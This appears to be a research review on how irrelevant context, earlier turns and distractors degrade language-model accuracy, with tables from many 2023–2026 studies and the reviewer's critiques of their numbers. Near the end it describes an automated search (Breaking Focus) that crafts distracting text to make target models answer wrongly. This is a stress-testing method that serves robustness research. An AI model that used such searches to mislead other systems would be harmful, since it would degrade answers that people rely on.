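People read whole replies rather than next-token scores. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a complete sentence. For a context sentence c of L tokens and a question q, they compute

E = (1/L) × Σᵢ [log P(cᵢ | c, q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) − log P(cᵢ | q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)]

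The first term is the log-probability of each token when the sentence appears before the question, and the second is the token's log-probability when it doesn't. Suppose the context is "Paris is part of France." and the question is "Which country is Tokyo in?" A positive E means that the sentence about Paris is a more likely reply when it appears before the question.

Across six models, E averaged 2.02 for facts like these, which makes each token about 7.5 times as probable and a six-token sentence about 180,000 times as probable. But this measure mixes entrainment with induction. Once a reply has begun "Paris is part of", it matches the start of the earlier sentence, and that match triggers induction heads. Every token except the first follows such a match.

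Liu and Chu also let the models write their own answers. The table shows accuracy with no added sentence, with a true sentence about another subject, and with a false one about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France."

| Model | No added sentence | True, other subject | False, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
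| Gemma-2-9B | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, chat version | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

The middle column is the better test of distraction. A false statement about Tokyo is relevant to a question about Tokyo, so a model that repeats it may be deferring to the user. Niu and colleagues avoided this problem by using false statements only about other subjects. With true sentences about another subject, the chat versions lost at most 6.5 points, much less than the versions without chat training. The Gemma model without chat training did worse after a true sentence than after a false one, which entrainment doesn't explain. The added sentence may have led the model to predict a different kind of text.

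In Liu and Chu's test, switching off entrainment heads restored less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. They ran a separate search for each of 16 relations and kept the heads that at least half of the searches had selected. Switching off these shared heads, 2 to 4 percent of the total, reduced E from 2.02 to 1.11. A true sentence about another subject had lowered average accuracy from 77.5 to 60.7 percent, and switching off the shared heads raised it only to 64.5 percent. Switching off the heads selected for each relation reduced E almost to zero but raised accuracy only to 62.1 percent.

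If entrainment caused most of the errors, removing it should have helped more. Part of the explanation is that switching off heads itself does some harm. When there was no added sentence, it lowered scores by about two points for the shared heads and seven for the others. The models without chat training also lower the average. The chat version of Llama recovered 4.5 of the 5.1 points it had lost, and the chat version of Gemma recovered 5.4 of 9.2. So entrainment heads may well explain much of the loss in chat models, where the loss is already small.

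### Larger models copy differently

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured token-level entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement raised the logit of its distracting word by 9.7 in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. A random word's logit rose by 0.8 in the smallest and 2.0 in the largest. The team interprets this to mean that larger models are better both at copying and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they learned in training. A random word contains no claim to reject, so only the better copying affects its logit.

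Liu and Chu found a different pattern in newer models with up to 72 billion parameters, where larger models were less likely to repeat a whole sentence from the context. In the Qwen3 family, including an opinion statement in the context made each of its tokens about 50 times as probable in the 0.6B model and 29 times as probable in the 32B model. But the pull of false statements grew slightly with size, the opposite of the earlier result. It's hard to say which trend would hold for other models, because one study measured a single next word and the other a full sentence, and Cerebras-GPT dates from 2023.

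In the newer models, the context also raised the probability of sentences it didn't contain, and this effect was stronger in larger models. Liu and Chu suggest that small models mostly copy words, while large ones pick up topic and style. If they are right, a large model might not repeat "lentils" in a tax answer but could still write the answer like a recipe.

### Agents that repeat their own moves

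Copying can have worse consequences when a model works as an agent, taking one action after another and reading each result. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents treat their own past replies as examples to imitate, even when those replies were poor. The paper calls this conversational inertia, and it could be one source of the context pollution seen in chats.

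The paper's main evidence is a pattern in the attention weights. When the model writes the tenth token of a new reply, for instance, it attends unusually strongly to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. On a grid with the new reply along one side and an old one along the other, these high weights form a diagonal. The share of attention on past replies also grew as the conversation got longer, while the share on the user's messages stayed about the same.

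A maze experiment shows the effect on behaviour. Every run began at the same position, but the history contained either four sensible moves or a pointless loop (right, left, right, left). One version of the agent could read only its last six rounds, so the original loop soon dropped out of its context. The agent still scored just 3.1 after starting with the loop, presumably because it had already copied the loop into its newer moves and each copy served as an example for the next. When the system regularly deleted all but the latest round, the score was 32.8.

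To reduce inertia, Wan and colleagues developed Context Preference Learning. At each step, the model proposes one action after reading its full history and another after reading only the recent part. Training then makes the second action more likely than the first. Nobody has to label which action was better, because the method assumes that the action based on less history contains less imitation.

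This training cut diagonal attention in Qwen3-8B by about 11 percent. The model's average score over eight environments rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history, and from 68.9 to 72.5 with regular deletion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.6 points with deletion and lost 0.4 with the full history.

Wan and colleagues say they haven't proved that diagonal attention causes the failures. They point out that training reduced diagonal attention more than it reduced attention to past replies in general, so the model hadn't simply learned to ignore its history. But agents often use the same layout for every reply, with the action in roughly the same place, so matching positions would contain similar words. Strong attention between those positions could then be a result of the repetition rather than its cause. A more direct test would be to block only the diagonal links and check whether the agent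 stops repeating itself.

### A true fact about the wrong object

A model can also keep track of who said what and still use the wrong piece of information. Song, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied two models that take speech as input, MOSS-Audio and MiMo-Audio, in *The Right Source Is Not Enough*. In one example, the audio describes a woman's orange backpack and purple suitcase. MOSS-Audio correctly answers "orange" when asked about the backpack, but gives the same answer when asked about the suitcase.

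In the main multiple-choice test, MOSS gave the answer that belonged to the other object or event in 15.1 percent of cases, and MiMo in 5.3 percent. Song and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the models' internal numbers. One probe identified which utterance the question was about, and two others matched the answer options to the utterances. All three were right on 79 percent of these errors for MOSS and 94.5 percent for MiMo, so the models usually contained the information needed for the right answer but didn't use it.

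Both models gave the distracting answer more often when they had to choose from a list than when they answered freely. On 2,048 matched questions, MiMo gave it 94 times in multiple choice and 22 times in free answers, while MOSS gave it 175 and 151 times. The team then blocked access to the irrelevant utterance in the later layers, and for free answers also blocked it for every newly written token. This left two errors for MOSS and three for MiMo in free answers, but 131 for MOSS and 57 for MiMo in multiple choice. The early layers had already changed how the model represented the options before the block took effect.

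Further tests traced much of this change to the keys of the answer options. In attention, each token has a key, which affects how much weight it gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Song and colleagues found pairs of conversations where changing only the irrelevant utterance turned a right answer into a wrong one. They copied the keys of the answer options from the successful run into the failed one, without changing either utterance. This corrected 269 of 273 errors in MOSS and 113 of 123 in MiMo. The irrelevant utterance had apparently led the model to give one option too much weight.

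Training can reduce the problem. Researchers changed one fact at a time and trained the models on one question whose answer should change and one whose answer should not. On new conversations built from the same templates, MOSS's rate of distracting answers fell from 15.7 to 3.3 percent.

Most of these conversations were artificial, and Song and colleagues warn against treating the results as failure rates for real ones. When the team used recorded natural speech and replaced neutral utterances with ones that named wrong options, MiMo's accuracy fell by 8.6 points with audio and by 17.9 with written transcripts, so the problem isn't limited to sound. Outside speech, several of the tests that found a loss after unrelated chats used multiple-choice questions, and those losses may overstate how much accuracy drops on open questions.

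### From one sentence to a long chat

The entrainment experiments mostly put a word or sentence directly before the question, without turn markers, which resembles pasted text more than an old conversation turn. In the study of intrusion heads, the longest added texts were paragraphs of about 100 tokens in the initial analysis and some longer documents in later tests. Kukreja and colleagues note that they haven't shown that their results hold for multi-turn conversations.

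The boosts that irrelevant text gives to individual words can't simply add up over a long chat. In Llama-3.1-8B, an irrelevant sentence raised its distracting word to an average probability of 0.0025. If 500 different words each got a boost that size, they would together take more than half of the probability, and the model could hardly answer anything. GPT-4o lost less than seven points after 64,000 tokens of unrelated chat, so the boost per word must be much smaller in long conversations, at least in models like that one.

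The pull of earlier text may weaken with distance. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models became worse at repeating a random sequence as the distance to the first copy grew. Repetition strengthens the pull. Song and colleagues kept the number of utterances at nine and found that a wrong option's score rose with each additional utterance that mentioned it. A word that came up once, fifty messages ago, probably has little pull left, while a name or phrase that recurs in every reply could have a lot. Researchers could measure the effect of distance directly by placing the same sentence one, ten and fifty turns before a question and recording the logit of its key word each time.

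## How does a model tell the current query from what came before?

When a user switches from asking about soup to asking about tax, a model has to identify who wrote each message, detect that the topic has changed, and use only the earlier turns that are still relevant. Experiments from 2026 suggest that these abilities are largely separate. Several models correctly label a message as the start of a new topic but, in the same reply, list old messages as relevant to it.

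### How models mark their own messages

The chat template shows who sent each message, but its markers are ordinary input, and a model might not treat its own messages any differently from a user's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested this in 25 open models. They wrote short neutral descriptions and put each one in the model's turn, in a user message and in a system message. The words were identical, so any difference in how a model represented them had to come from the template. For each text, the team computed

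R = D(user, system) / ½[D(model, user) + D(model, system)]

where D is the distance between the model's internal representations of the text in two roles. If R is near 1, the text in the model's own turn is no more distinctive than in the other roles. If it is 0.25, that version is on average four times as far from the other two as they are from each other. In Qwen3.8-27B, R was 0.26 after the first layer.

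By the team's criterion, 13 of the 25 models internally marked their own messages in this way. Only seven of these, and none of the other 12, could also identify which messages were theirs. When the team asked who had written a message, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for text in its own turn and at most 0.07 for the same text elsewhere.

The mark also seems to cause a model to recognize its own message. In six models, the team replaced a small part of the representation of the model's own message with the values the same text had as a user message. The models then almost never claimed the message as their own, but they could still report the last number in it.

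This ability can depend on small details of the template. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier replies. When Li and colleagues removed the block, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, so the word "assistant" in the marker had little effect on its own. The model did better when it reasoned in writing first, and still identified 63 percent of its messages as its own.

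Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models also judge authorship partly by style, not just by role markers. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own text than text by four other models. Putting the text in the model's turn raised its confidence further. The version without chat training showed no special response to its own text, so chat training probably creates this response.

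A model may mark whole messages without storing each fact according to who mentioned it. *Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several people or things at once, found no separate "user slot" and "assistant slot" for them. But details from the user seemed to remain detectable for more turns than details from the model.

### The same mistake in another role

How a model treats an error can depend on where the error appears. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the wrong step word for word outside the reasoning, either as a user message or in a system message labelled "memory". For maths problems, the table shows the percentage of replies that explicitly identified the step as wrong.

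| Model | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated as "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside role produced a statistically significant gain. The gain for gpt-oss-20B wasn't significant, but this model already caught most of the errors.

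Repetition alone doesn't explain the gains, because repeating the wrong step inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised the rate only from 16.7 to 23.3 percent. The role label may not explain all of them either, since putting the repeated step in plain brackets raised the rate to 33.3 percent. A system message with a nonsense label gave 30 percent, so for this model the word "memory" seems to have mattered more than the system role. Each condition had 30 problems, so the ten-point gap between the brackets and the user message is only three replies.

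The models also didn't get significantly more final answers right. Qwen2.5-72B already reached the right answer in 76.7 percent of cases when the error was only in its reasoning, and this rose to 80 percent with the "memory" message. It often recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. Llama-3.3-70B's final accuracy fell from 70 to 56.7 percent with the "memory" message, though this could be chance.

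Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the step but don't treat it as a separate claim they can reject. That might help explain why models build on errors in their earlier replies, but the evidence is indirect. The planted errors were in written reasoning rather than visible replies, and the team kept only problems where the model hadn't corrected the error unprompted.

### Joining two conversations

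The same user wrote the soup request and the tax question, so the model has to tell from the wording that the topic has changed. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could recognize a change of topic and whether they then dropped the old one.

The Netflix team built its test by joining the start of one conversation to the start of another from the same collection. It made 625 joined conversations from TopiOCQA, a collection of factual questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, and 330 from MSC, a collection of long chats between people playing characters. The first user turn after the join is a pivot, meaning it starts a new topic, and the test counts every other user turn as a refinement of the current topic.

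At each user turn after the first, the model had to give a short answer, label the turn as a pivot or a refinement, and list any earlier messages relevant to it. The correct list is empty for a pivot.

Sinha and colleagues score the labels with F1, which for pivots is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of pivots the model caught, FP the number of refinements it wrongly called pivots, and FN the number of pivots it missed. To score the lists, they use the over-carry rate, the share of pivots at which the model still marks earlier turns as relevant:

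OC = (1/|I|) × Σₜ 1[the list at turn t is not empty]

where I is the set of pivots, |I| is their number, and the sum runs over them. The bracket counts as 1 if the list contains anything and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four pivots, and a model lists no old messages at two of them, one message at another and five at the last. Its over-carry rate is 2/4, or 0.5. Listing one old message counts as much as listing five.

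| Model | TopiOCQA: pivot F1 | TopiOCQA: over-carry | MSC: pivot F1 | MSC: over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.546 | 0.781 | 0.634 | 0.957 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.945 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.214 | 0.756 | 0.295 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4 | 0.367 | 0.002 | 0.486 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.612 | 0.446 | 0.812 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.002 | 0.618 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.373 | 0.029 | 0.497 | 0.203 |
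| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.006 | 0.703 | 0.109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.871 | 0.004 | 0.713 | 0.048 |
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.003 | 0.763 | 0.309 |

(The last four models reason in writing first.)

Good detection and a low over-carry rate don't always go together. GPT-4o-mini had the best pivot score on MSC, yet it listed at least one old message at every pivot. OpenAI's o3 was almost perfect on TopiOCQA, but on MSC it listed old messages at 31 percent of the pivots. GPT-4o did worse than o3 at detecting pivots on MSC but had a much lower over-carry rate.

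### Which step fails?

A low F1 score can come from missed pivots or from false alarms. Sinha and colleagues also report an F1 score for refinements, so it is possible to estimate which kind of error each model made. Let Fₚ and Fᵣ be the F1 scores for pivots and refinements, N the number of labelled turns and E the number of wrong labels. Then

E = N / [1 + Fₚ/(2(1 − Fₚ)) + Fᵣ/(2(1 − Fᵣ))]

TP = E × Fₚ/(2(1 − Fₚ))

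Gemma-3-12B scored 0.546 for pivots and 0.887 for refinements on the 5,700 labelled turns from TopiOCQA. If these scores pool all the turns and each joined conversation has one pivot, the model mislabelled about 1,030 turns but caught about 620 of the 625 pivots, so nearly all its mistakes were refinements labelled as pivots. It also listed old messages at 78 percent of the pivots, so at about three quarters of them or more, it must have labelled the turn correctly and still kept old messages.

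By the same estimate, Llama-3.1-8B caught about four in five of the TopiOCQA pivots, and the other models caught nearly all of them. The poor scores there mostly reflect refinements that models mistook for new topics. This contradicts some of the paper's own descriptions. Sinha and colleagues write that Phi-4 misses many pivots and that Mistral-7B often treats the joined conversation as one thread. Their scores imply that Phi-4 caught nearly every pivot, and that Mistral-7B called about nine in ten refinements new topics. (Some false alarms may have been reasonable, since TopiOCQA's original conversations also switch topics, but o3's near-perfect score suggests that this affected few turns.)

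On MSC, o3 and GPT-4o-mini seem to fail at different steps. o3 missed an estimated 30 percent of the pivots, almost the same as its over-carry rate, so it may have kept old messages mainly when it didn't notice the change of topic. GPT-4o-mini caught about 90 percent of the pivots but still kept old messages.

A model can have a low over-carry rate without good judgement. One that never listed any earlier message would score zero, but it would lose the recipe when the user wrote "make it shorter". Sinha and colleagues didn't measure how often models leave out messages they need, because deciding which messages a refinement needs would take human judgement. Phi-4's rate of 0.002 on TopiOCQA is therefore hard to interpret, especially since the model labelled about four in ten refinements as pivots.

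All ten models had higher over-carry rates on MSC. Sinha and colleagues suggest that chat training rewards models for keeping a friendly conversation going. The boundary is also less obvious in small talk, where two unrelated chats may both mention food or family, whereas a pivot in factual questions usually brings in a new name or event.

### Cue phrases and late pivots

In a second version of the test, the team began each pivot with a phrase such as "switching gears" or "on a different note". Every model's pivot score rose on both collections, though often only slightly. The largest gain was Llama-3.1-8B's on MSC, from 0.548 to 0.774. By the estimate above, it went from catching about half the pivots to about four in five. Its over-carry rate barely fell, from 0.945 to 0.927, so the phrase helped it detect the new topic but did little to make it drop the old one.

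On MSC, o3's pivot score rose from 0.763 to 0.861 and its over-carry rate fell from 0.309 to 0.176. These improvements fit the idea that o3's main difficulty was noticing the change. Gemma-3-12B's over-carry rate on TopiOCQA rose from 0.781 to 0.837 despite the phrase. A user who writes "new topic" can therefore expect some models to recognize the change, but not necessarily to ignore the earlier turns.

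Sinha and colleagues also varied the pivot's position between the second and twentieth user turns of TopiOCQA conversations. Pivot scores fell for most models as the pivot came later, and fell faster for models without written reasoning. They conclude that late pivots are harder to detect.

Part of this decline could be a product of the F1 score. A later pivot comes after more refinements, and each of these is another chance for a false alarm. If a model always catches the one pivot and wrongly flags a share f of n refinements, then

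F1 = 2 / (2 + f × n)

If the false-alarm rate f is 5 percent and we ignore the turns after the pivot, the score is 1 for a pivot at the second turn and 0.69 for one at the twentieth, even though the model detects both equally well. Sinha and colleagues do say that GPT-4o missed more of the late pivots, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole decline. The over-carry rate, which false alarms don't affect, fluctuated without a clear trend.

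### From listed messages to answers

The joins make the correct labels certain, but they are artificial. Real users often change the subject only partly, for example from soup to the tax on the market stall where they sell it. Sinha and colleagues count every join as a complete change of subject, and they tested only English. Their ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe current models.

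More fundamentally, the test records which messages a model lists as relevant, not which ones affect its answer. The required format put the answer first, then the label, then the list, so a model that followed it without reasoning beforehand had already answered when it wrote the list. GPT-4o-mini may have listed old chat that had no effect on its answer, and o3 may have been influenced by messages it didn't list. Sinha and colleagues didn't score the answers.

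*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores models' answers when users consider a change and then reject it. In one example, a user working out the cost of four bags suggests two instead, then decides to stay with four. The right answer is still $300, but a model that acts on the rejected idea gets $150. The team tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 414 tasks that users revealed piece by piece.

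| What the user added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.4 |
| Two questions clarifying a detail | 51.0 |
| A change, then a rejection of it | 47.4 |

Harmless questions lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so extra discussion accounts for about half of the eight-point loss. The other 3.6 points seem to come from models sometimes acting on an idea the user has rejected. A rejected change also lowered accuracy from 91.7 to 84.2 percent when everything was in one message, so turn boundaries can't be the only cause.

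Liu and colleagues distinguished working out what the user wants from carrying it out. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tried to measure the two separately in conversations where users switch to a related task. After each turn, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 what the user now wanted. Its answer was right 98 percent of the time when the user had changed one detail, 89 percent after one task switch and 82 percent after two.

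They also gave GPT-5.5 database questions. It answered 80 percent correctly when each question came alone and 65 percent after two task switches. When they restated the complete current request at every turn, accuracy rose to 75 percent. This suggests that most of the loss came from trouble working out the current request from the conversation. The remaining gap could mean that old turns still interfere when the request is clear, but it is only five answers out of 100.

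## Can stronger models and longer reasoning ignore distractors?

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, have little trouble with an irrelevant sentence in a school maths problem. They do much worse when the irrelevant text resembles the question, and some still score several points lower after one unrelated exchange. Longer reasoning helps when users keep revising their requirements in a long conversation, but it makes wrong answers more likely on some trick questions.

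### One stray sentence in a maths problem

Much of this research goes back to GSM-IC, a test that Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. It adds one irrelevant sentence to a school maths problem. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is what she spends on soap in a year. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48. The added sentence is about Maria's neighbor, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With that sentence included, the model answered $96 when it reasoned step by step and $960 when it first split the problem into smaller questions. It reached $960 by assuming that Maria also shopped every ten months.

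The team started from 100 problems and varied the topic, names and numbers in the added sentence. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95 of the original problems with step-by-step reasoning, but only 72.4 percent of 4,000 altered versions. It solved every version of only six problems. Its accuracy was 63.1 percent when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7 percent when it was on another topic. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8 percent.

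The choice of problems probably exaggerates the drop. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Codex got about 60 percent right on ordinary problems from the same collection, so it may have barely solved some of the 95, and any change of wording might have made it fail those. Testing it on harmlessly reworded problems with no irrelevant sentence would have shown how many it failed for this reason.

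### More reasoning about a trivial question

Codex is long obsolete, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models stay accurate on GSM-IC even when they reason at length. Gema and colleagues therefore wrote new distractors for an even simpler task. The prompt begins with a line such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes one to five irrelevant mathematical statements, such as probabilities, before the question.

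The researchers studied reasoning length in two ways. In some runs, they told the model how many tokens to spend on reasoning. In others, they asked the same question five times without mentioning length, and compared the shortest answers with the longest.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when its reasoning was short, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning got longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 was right in 70 percent of its shortest answers and 30 percent of its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it reasoned less. The models' written reasoning often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, apparently to use everything in the prompt.

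Claude Opus 4's result is better evidence than DeepSeek R1's that long reasoning causes errors, because Claude's accuracy also dropped when the researchers set the length. DeepSeek R1's large drop appeared only when the model chose its own length, and a model that is already confused may write more. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers generally tend to come with longer reasoning, and that accuracy usually rises with length at first and then falls.

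Familiar wording can mislead a model too. One question imitates a famous puzzle about shared birthdays but asks only how many rooms there are (one). Models tended to start solving the famous puzzle instead. Adding distractors made them more accurate on this question, o3 most of all, probably because that puzzle became harder to recognize.

### Unrelated chats and lookalike text

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, NoisyBench, in *Lost in the Noise*. It draws on eleven existing test sets: three with questions about documents; three on reasoning in maths, science and logic; three on alignment (for example, whether a model relies on stereotypes); and two on using software tools to serve customers. The model gets each question alone, with a random document, with a random chat from real chatbot logs, or with lookalike text that fits the topic but doesn't help. Gemini-2.5-Pro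 wrote most of the lookalike text, while the document tests already had misleading documents. Most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long.

The table gives each model's ordinary average over the eleven tests, calculated from the scores in the paper.

| Model | Question alone | Random document | Unrelated chat | Lookalike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
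| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

Unrelated chat lowered every model's average by about 10 to 14 points, but the loss varied widely by task. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost less than three points on each document test, 12 on graduate-level science and 35 on the retail customer-service task. The retail task is itself a conversation, so the model may have had more trouble separating it from the unrelated chat. If the chats were given as pasted text rather than as separate turns, losses in an ordinary conversation could differ.

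Models may have lost some points because the scoring couldn't recognize the format of their answers, as in the earlier experiments with exam questions, rather than because the answers were wrong. For example, the smallest DeepSeek model scored 17.3 percent on the multiple-choice science questions after unrelated chat, which is worse than random guessing.

The paper's headline drop of "up to 80%" comes from the same model, and it depends on the kind of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which for n scores is

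H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A single score near zero sharply lowers a harmonic mean. With lookalike text, the model's score on the retail task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that one score contributes over 70 percent of the sum of reciprocals in the mean's denominator. The harmonic mean falls by 80.6 percent, while the ordinary average falls by about 45 percent, which is still a severe loss.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text is enough to make models misaligned, but the figures they cite come from tests with lookalike text. On the stereotype test, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 94 to 60.5 percent with lookalike text, but only to 90 percent with a random document and 84 percent with unrelated chat.

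The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models used and the less accurate they were. When Lee and colleagues compared short and long answers to the same question, the long ones were less accurate on every test with lookalike text, but more accurate on some tests without it. The researchers didn't control the length, so the extra reasoning could again be a symptom of confusion rather than the cause of the errors.

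Larger models resisted distractors better, although in the Qwen3 family the improvement was small beyond 8 billion parameters. In DistractionIF, however, larger Qwen3 models obeyed more leftover instructions. Larger models may be better at recognizing useless information but also more likely to act on a sentence that reads like a command.

Lee and colleagues trained three models to resist distractors, using reinforcement learning with an added reward for finding and citing the useful information in a noisy prompt. With unrelated chat, Qwen3-4B's harmonic mean rose from 34.8 to 40.8, but a reward for correct answers alone raised it to 39.2. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained only about one point. They also report a 55 percent gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, which seems to be a calculation error. The eleven scores behind it have a harmonic mean of about 44.7, not the printed 55.5, so the gain is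 about 25 percent. The trained model also did better on questions without distractors, so part of the improvement probably didn't come from ignoring noise.

### Shorter reasoning after an unrelated turn

Unrelated text often makes models think less, although NoisyBench might suggest that distracted models think too much. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five reasoning models on problems presented alone, after a different problem in an earlier turn, or after a long passage of Shakespeare in the same message. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 400 olympiad-level maths problems and on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond.

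| Model | Maths, alone | Maths, after earlier turn | Maths, after Shakespeare | Science, alone | Science, after earlier turn | Science, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.0 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 72.5 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
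| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 81.6 | 73.2 | 78.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash lost less than a point on each test when the earlier turn was included, while Kimi K2 Thinking lost more than eight points on the science test. With this many questions, losses of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The pasted Shakespeare lowered scores more than the earlier turn did in six of the ten comparisons, which isn't clear evidence that turn markers protect these models. The two texts also differ in length and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the markers.

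On the science questions, all five models wrote 58 to 74 percent less reasoning when the earlier turn was included. On easier maths problems, Qwen3-32B took almost as long to reach its first candidate answer with the earlier turn as without it. Most of the reduction came after that answer, when the model would normally check its work.

Rodionov and colleagues confirmed that the context itself reduces checking. They took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model generate them again with different amounts of irrelevant text before the problem. The model stopped reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21 percent of cases with no added text and in 46 percent with about 16,000 added tokens. With the added tokens, it also wrote "wait" and "alternatively" less often. The reasoning before the removed tokens was identical, so the added text must have caused the difference.

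Less checking doesn't always reduce accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning on science questions shrank by 74 percent, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so much of its usual checking may have been unnecessary. With pasted text, two other models lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard maths problems, where a second look is more likely to catch a mistake. Lookalike text tends to lengthen reasoning and unrelated text tends to shorten it, so a simple rule to always reason more, or always reason less, wouldn't cover both cases.

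### Searching for the worst distractor

A researcher can also look for text that a particular model handles badly. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, automated this for multiple-choice questions. (This is a different team from the one that studied context pollution.) One model adds irrelevant context meant to make a wrong option tempting, and the target model answers the altered question several times. The search then builds on the most promising versions, which it ranks by

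V = exp(α / r) × depth^(−γ)

where r is the share of correct answers, depth is the number of rounds of additions so far, and α and γ are constants. The team set α to 2 and γ to 1. After one round, a question that the target still answers correctly every time has a value of about 7, while one it gets right half the time has a value of about 55. When r reaches zero, the search has succeeded and saves the question.

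Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 84.3 percent accuracy on the original questions. Their average fell to 77.4 percent with irrelevant context that a model wrote in one attempt, without a search, and to 32.3 percent with irrelevant context produced using a search.

The last figure is close to a worst case. Suppose each new distractor has an 8 percent chance of spoiling a correct answer, about the rate without a search. If the search tries 20 distractors and their effects are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81 percent. The effects aren't actually independent, because some questions are more fragile than others, but trying more distractors still raises the chance that one works. A classifier also removed questions that looked hard to disrupt, which lowers the scores further. The 77.4 percent figure better reflects the effect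 of typical irrelevant context.

Some of the errors the search finds may also be flaws in the test. An automated check was meant to reject additions that changed a question's meaning, but no such check is perfect. Because the search selects for "wrong" answers, it will favour any addition that passes the check but changes the right answer. The results still matter if someone writes misleading context on purpose, and the examples are useful for training. Training on such examples raised the score of a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 19.5 to 68.0 percent on questions with additions found by the search.

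### Failures from real conversations

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, started instead from failures in real use. The team, from Tencent and Peking University, reviewed faulty conversations with a large Chinese chatbot and identified six recurring problems. To test for these, they wrote 209 artificial conversations of 12 to 76 turns and inserted turns that had no bearing on the right answer. The table gives an example of each problem and the best score among 22 model configurations.

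| What the model must do | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember a passing detail | The user mentions cat hair, then asks for flowers 43 turns later; lilies can kill cats | GPT-5.5, 71.2 |
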